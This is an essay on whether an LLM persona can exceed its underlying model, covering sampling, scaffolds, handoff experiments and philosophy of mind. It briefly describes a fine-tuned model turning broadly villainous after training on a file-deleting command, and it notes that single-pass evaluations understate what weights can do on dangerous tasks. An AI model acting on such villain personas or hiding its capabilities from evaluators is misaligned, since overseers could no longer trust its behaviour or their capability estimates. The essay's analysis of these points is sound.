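On present evidence, short training from a base model mostly makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. Longer training, harder problems and outside guidance can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of samples. Nobody can show by sampling that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero, so "new ability" has to mean success within a stated number of samples.

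### A boundary that moves with training

In 2015, the program AlphaGo Fan beat the European Go champion using two networks and a tree search. Silver and colleagues rate it at 3,144, only 89 points above AlphaGo Zero's later network playing without search. With a better design and further training, a network could nearly match in one pass per move the strength of play that had once taken many.

Writing out the steps of a multiplication adds little once training has taught an assistant's model to multiply in a single pass. So a claim that a character can do more than its model can in one pass holds only for specific weights, such as those of a particular base model or a particular version after reinforcement learning.

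Comparisons with what the model can do in many samples need the same care, because training can also shrink the range of problems it can solve that way. Yue and colleagues' trained model failed on four AIME problems that its base model had solved, so a character running on the newer weights may be more reliable but still miss answers that the older weights occasionally gave.

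## Whether the character exceeds the model

Besides naming particular weights, a claim that a character exceeds its model has to specify what else counts as the model. People use the word for at least four things:

1. The next-token function is what one forward pass computes.
2. The sampling loop consists of the weights and the few lines of code that run them repeatedly on their own output.
3. The closed scaffold consists of the weights and the program that gets the most out of them without bringing in outside information about the problem.
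4. The deployed system is everything behind a product's name, including search, code interpreters and sometimes several networks.

The literature contains several of these uses. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "model" for the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define the simulator as the base model plus the sampling procedure and a suitable user interface, which is close to the sampling loop. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that some versions of GPT-5 route each message to one of several internal models, so a deployed system may have more than one set of weights.

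### One solved problem, four verdicts

Suppose an assistant has to give the arrangement of five cups after 1,000 shuffles. In one pass, it can only guess among the 120 possible arrangements. If it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, and each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain is right about 37% of the time. If a scaffold samples each step repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, and errors are independent, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run falls to about one in a million.

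| Meaning of "the model" | How often it succeeds | Has the assistant exceeded it? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token function | 1 time in 120 | Yes |
| Sampling loop | 37% of the time | Only in reliability |
| Closed scaffold | Almost always | No |
| Deployed system with a code interpreter | Almost always, in far fewer passes | No |

All four verdicts describe the same run, so the run cannot show which definition is right.

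The sampling loop and the closed scaffold need further limits before anyone can apply them. A claim about what the loop can do must state the number of samples, just as the claims about new abilities from training must. The closed scaffold needs a rule about prompts, because a prompt can contain the answer. One reasonable rule is that the program and its prompts must be written before anyone sees the question.

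Even with this rule, nobody knows which scaffold is best. Robert Kralisch, an independent AI safety researcher, told Petillo in an interview that getting the maximum performance out of a language model is still an unsolved problem, and that even "please" and "thank you" change the quality of the replies. Experiments can therefore establish only a minimum for what the weights can do in a closed scaffold.

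### Why the character might exceed the model

The argument that the character exceeds the model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is what one forward pass computes.
2. The character solves problems that no pass can solve.
3. Therefore the character exceeds the model.

The first premise, which measures the model by a single pass, is a choice of definition, and few people stick to it. One pass produces probabilities for a single token, so by this definition any character that completes a sentence exceeds its model. The definition also compares a thousand passes with one, but doing more in a thousand passes than in one doesn't mean exceeding the model that runs them all. The definition is still useful in safety work, because anyone who monitors written reasoning needs to know what the model can do in one pass.

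The second premise is too strong. One pass can get any particular question right from memory or by luck, so the premise has to be about a class of questions. The theorems on fixed depth concern inputs of unlimited length, but a hundred layers may be enough for any list of shuffles that fits into the input. The experiments support a weaker premise, that with certain weights one pass usually fails on questions that a written chain usually gets right. The conclusion follows from this weaker premise and the first one.

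The second premise also assumes that a character solved the problem. That is true when the assistant writes out all 1,000 arrangements. With a vote at every step, each reply deals with one shuffle and only the program keeps track of the whole list, so the system solves the problem but no character in any of the rollouts does.

"Exceeds" also suggests a ranking, but the character and the model are hard to rank. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator is far more powerful than its characters in one sense, because its capacity is at least the sum of theirs. In another sense it is weaker, because a character can at least appear to have beliefs and goals, while the simulator has none.

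### Why the ability might be the model's own

The opposing argument is that the weights compute every step, so the character's whole ability belongs to the model. This is convincing for the plain sampling loop, because the code around the network only draws tokens and appends them. A child could do the same with dice and a pencil, given the network's probabilities.

But the inference doesn't hold in general. A clerk may do all the sums in a bridge design and still be unable to design a bridge. The language model in Schuurmans's universal computer only had to look up 29 simple cases. If computing the steps were enough to have the ability, that model could do everything a computer can. Whether the ability is the model's own therefore depends on what the scaffold contributes.

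A scaffold can supply the method. In the Towers of Hanoi run, the prompt contained a strategy that models usually produce without being given it, so the researchers supplied something the weights already contained. If the model could not have produced the method, whoever wrote the prompt gets the credit for it.

A scaffold can also supply memory. A file that holds only what the model wrote adds no information about the problem, but it can greatly change the result, as the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses suggests. If the scaffold also selects what to keep, it may add knowledge. For example, the code in the Hanoi run discarded impossible positions, so it contained one of the puzzle's constraints.

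The contribution of a check can be put into numbers. If a model produces the right answer with probability p and an exact checker picks it out, the selection supplies about

log₂(1/p)

bits of information. For p = 5% this is 4.3 bits, and for one success in 10,000 it is 13.3 bits. Now suppose that the right answer is one particular proof that takes 1,000 bits to write down. A program that typed at random would need all 1,000 bits from the checker, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs only 13.3. Nearly all of the work is then the model's. But if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing needs only 10 bits, and a model that takes a thousand attempts has contributed nothing. Rare successes are thus much better evidence of ability in writing long proofs than in contests with short numerical answers.

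Often the credit for a score cannot be divided between the model's weights and the scaffold, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose that a weak model scores 10% alone and 20% in a scaffold, while a strong model scores 30% alone and 90% in the same scaffold. The scaffold adds 10 points to the weak model's score and 60 to the strong model's.

### What the text can hold

A thought experiment from the time of GPT-3 limits how much credit the character can take. Imagine a machine that takes in a still picture and opens a window onto a parallel world that continues from it. If the people behind the window do something stupid, the reason lies in their brains, not in the machine. One would then try a picture of a situation more likely to contain clever people, or run the same picture again.

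A language model carries far less detail about a person than this machine does. The parallel world runs on our physics, so each person in it has a complete brain. The network passes on text from moment to moment, which describes a person far more coarsely than a list of neurons would. The prompt and the rollout hold too little machinery to implement a mind, so the network must do much of a character's thinking. A stupid character may therefore show that the network is bad at turning a description of a clever person into clever reasoning.

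The prompt can be at fault too. It may describe someone who would give a stupid answer, which the network then correctly portrays. It may also be a poor starting point for any character. Repetitive text can send the rollout into a loop, and an unusual style can leave knowledge the network has unused. If the conclusion comes before the evidence, the character may rationalise instead of reasoning. The person who proposed the thought experiment was almost certain that 15 minutes of tinkering with the prompt would improve GPT-3's results on any task, and that an hour or a day would improve them further. On this view, results from typical prompts greatly understate what the network can portray, but some characters are stupid because the network is weak.

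The sizes of the text and the network support the part of the argument about machinery. At 17 bits per token, a thousand tokens carry at most about two kilobytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter network take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. More than text flows between passes. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes token 101, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. But the weights compute all these vectors from the text, so the vectors count as the network's work. The difference in size is not conclusive, because two kilobytes can hold a powerful algorithm, although the algorithm would still need something to run it.

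Research on personas inside networks supports both halves of the argument. In one case that Beckmann and Butlin describe, training a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files also made it name Hitler as a dinner guest. Such a narrow task can hardly have taught the model a villain's views on other subjects. The weights must already have contained those views, and training only made them easier to elicit. In another study they cite, the internal direction that marks a statement as true or false depended on the persona the model was playing. The choice of character may therefore affect what the network treats as true, as well as how it writes.

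The claim about tinkering has held up less well. Telling current assistants that they are experts rarely makes them more accurate, though Olmo's two-token opening shows that large effects of this kind still exist in base models.

### Notebooks, rooms and virtual machines

Philosophers argued about similar questions long before language models existed. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, then Otto believed that the museum was at that address before he looked it up. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts its entries and endorsed them when he wrote them. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this past endorsement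 is necessary.

A chain of thought resembles Otto's notebook in that every pass can use the whole text, and later steps mostly build on earlier ones without rechecking them. The condition about past endorsement would separate a chain that the model wrote from one that an experimenter inserted. On this view, the text is part of the thinker. The thinker is therefore the whole sampling loop, and the assistant that multiplies 347 by 86 in three lines has not exceeded anything.

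Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a notebook does not become part of a person's thinking just because they use it. The objection is weaker for a language model, because a person who loses the notebook still has a mind, while a network without any text computes nothing.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written replies convince Chinese speakers outside the room that he knows the language. Searle concludes that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would not either. Defenders of the systems reply say that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without understanding a word of Chinese.

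According to the virtual-mind reply, running the program may create a mind that is neither the man nor the room. For instance, one room could produce a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker who know different things, so neither could be identical to the room.

The weights of a language model correspond to the rules in Searle's Chinese room, the rollout to the man's scratch paper, and the hardware to the man. Searle grants that the room gives good answers, so his argument doesn't settle who or what is able to give them. The virtual-mind reply is more relevant to characters. If two personas on one network receive different private documents, one can answer a question that the other cannot. Neither persona is therefore identical to the network, though being distinct from the network doesn't imply being able to do more than it can.

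Daniel Dennett came closest to describing a chain of thought. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he proposed that the brain is parallel hardware, and that culture and habits such as talking to oneself install a serial virtual machine on it. A virtual machine is a pattern in another machine's activity, as when a laptop imitates an old games console. Nobody asks whether the console exceeds the laptop, since the laptop can do everything the console does, but only once it has the right program.

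In this analogy, the program is mostly in a language model's weights when the model has learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and in the prompt when a user dictates an algorithm.

### What a user talks to

If a character is a thing in its own right, we still need to say what it is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. He uses the term "thread" for the sequence of computations that pass on one conversation's history. On his view, the thread multiplied 347 by 86, and each pass was a short part of its existence. The thread can do more than any one pass, much as a person can do more in an hour than in a second.

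Jonathan Birch regards the lasting conversation partner as an illusion, because data centres in different cities may process successive messages and only the transcript connects them. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a medical practice, in which a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit does not have one doctor, even if each doctor reads full transcripts of the earlier visits. The essay replies that a fairer comparison would also give every doctor the same brain state and history of experience, since a model receives the same weights and the same text each time. Chalmers compares the conversation partner to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists although many machines implement it.

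Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the conversation, not the network. They use Dennett's idea of real patterns, under which something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is an efficient way to predict its behavior. In Dungeons & Dragons, a queen's lines can be predicted from her player's mind, so there is no need to attribute a separate mind to her. They argue that a network has no unified mind that could take the player's place, and conclude that a character in a conversation plausibly has beliefs itself.

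A character's abilities may depend on how it behaves, regardless of where the computation takes place. If so, a character could actually exceed its language model if something other than the model did the computation.

### An algorithm in the prompt

Suppose a user gives the assistant complete instructions for solving sudokus, and the assistant follows them without a mistake. To find out whether the model could also have devised the method, we can test the assistant again without the instructions. If the score stays the same, the instructions were unnecessary. If it falls to zero, the model only carried out the user's method. A puzzle with a changed rule would show whether the model can adapt the method.

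The case also exposes a gap in the definition of a closed scaffold. The rule about prompts allows general instructions for sudokus, because they can exist before anyone sees a particular puzzle. A stricter rule would allow only instructions that the model has written itself.

### New weights halfway through

Engineers can stop one model partway through a chain of reasoning and have another finish it. If the ability lay wholly in the text, changing models would not affect the result. The earlier text would not matter if the ability lay wholly in the second model's weights.

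*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Gemma-3-4B, which scored 68.1% by itself, began each solution, and one of two other models finished it. The researchers chose the cuts by summing token log-probabilities, so "25%" means a quarter of that sum, not necessarily a quarter of the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

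| Model that finishes | Alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |

Both models gained from a long beginning, but Llama did worse with a short one than with no help.

Some of the gain may be copying, because a chain often states its answer before it ends. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's chain. The weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of AIME contest problems alone, but with complete chains they averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their successes began only once the right answer was in the portion they were given. When they could continue reasoning, 88% began before the answer appeared. A partial chain can therefore help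 another model reason, though a complete one may just give it the answer.

In longer tasks, an inherited history can also hinder the model that takes over. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models while an agent was fixing software bugs. They used a weaker and a stronger model from each family, Claude and GPT. The new model received either the full history or only the files as its predecessor had left them. In the table, 0 is the weaker model's success rate when working alone, and 100 is the stronger model's.

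| Switch | Full history | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger, Claude | 47 | 64 |
| Weaker to stronger, GPT | 36 | 84 |
| Stronger to weaker, Claude | 50 | 28 |
| Stronger to weaker, GPT | 79 | 53 |

A weak model did better when it continued from a strong model's notes, and a strong model did worse when it continued from a weak model's. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found the same tendency in formal reasoning, but in physics a DeepSeek model did better with the history of a much smaller Qwen model than with its own, possibly because it then hit the length limit less often. So performance depends on both the text and the weights, and the same text can help some models more than others.

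Philosophers disagree about whether the same character survives the switch. Chalmers thinks it is still one thread. Keeling and Street compare such a character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

Beckmann and Butlin think that the conversation then involves successive minds, because the new network must recompute all its internal vectors with different weights. In their example, Claude writes a line of verse that has to rhyme with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" is active before the line begins. If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit". Congdon imagines changing models at every token. He expects the text to remain coherent, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens.

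### A panel in which everyone is wrong

An applicant qualifies for a grant if she meets three conditions, and she meets all of them. Three personas examine her case, and each makes one mistake.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persona B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Persona C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

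If the personas voted on the last column, they would reject her unanimously. A program that takes a vote on each condition and then combines the results gets the right answer, which none of them gave. The philosopher Philip Pettit has used cases with this structure to argue that a group can hold a judgement that all its members reject.

The panel has exceeded every character in it, but it has not exceeded the model's weights if the scaffold is closed and the model itself worked out that the question has three parts. The personas are not essential, because sampling one persona three times on each condition could have produced the same votes. The method also would not help if all three personas had misjudged the same condition, as personas on one network often do.

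### A trivial model in a clever program

Suppose a scaffold sends every chess position to a strong chess engine and has a language model announce the engine's move in the voice of a grandmaster. The user meets a character who plays better than any human. By Keeling and Street's standard, we could predict the character's moves well by attributing deep knowledge of chess to it, although the language model may barely know the rules.

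This character exceeds the next-token function, the sampling loop and the closed scaffold, but not the deployed system, which includes the engine. If a tiny language model replaces the large one, the announcements become clumsier but the moves stay as strong, which shows that the skill lies in the engine.

A clever program counts differently if the model wrote it, as GPT-6 Astra did for the maze game with guards, because a much weaker model in the same setup would have had no such programs to run.

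### Which disagreements are about words

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to forbid the disputed words. Suppose two people disagree about the assistant with the cups, and neither may say "the model" or "exceed". Both accept that one pass yields only a guess, that a single chain is right 37% of the time, and that voting makes nearly every run right, so they have nothing left to disagree about and their dispute was verbal.

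Other disagreements remain after the ban because the two sides expect different results. Someone who credits the scaffold expects other weights to do about as well in it, as in the chess example, while someone who credits the weights expects them to do well in other scaffolds or without the dictated method. If a character fails, someone who blames the prompt expects a better prompt to succeed, while someone who blames the network expects every prompt to fail. One working prompt would settle this in favour of the first person, but no number of failed prompts would prove the second person right.

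Part of the dispute about swapped weights is testable too. If Beckmann and Butlin are right about "rabbit", a different model that takes over after "His hunger" should choose another rhyme more often than the original model would if it restarted from the same text. But they and Chalmers could agree on the result and still disagree about whether the conversation contained one mind or two. That question does not affect which problems the models solve, but it could matter for the welfare of AI systems, if they have any, because assessing welfare requires knowing how many individuals there are and how long each lasts.

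The choice of definition matters in practice for claims about what a model cannot do. A company may truthfully report that its model failed a dangerous task in one pass, or in a single rollout without tools. That result does not predict what the same weights will do in a thousand attempts with an exact checker, or in a scaffold that somebody else builds later.
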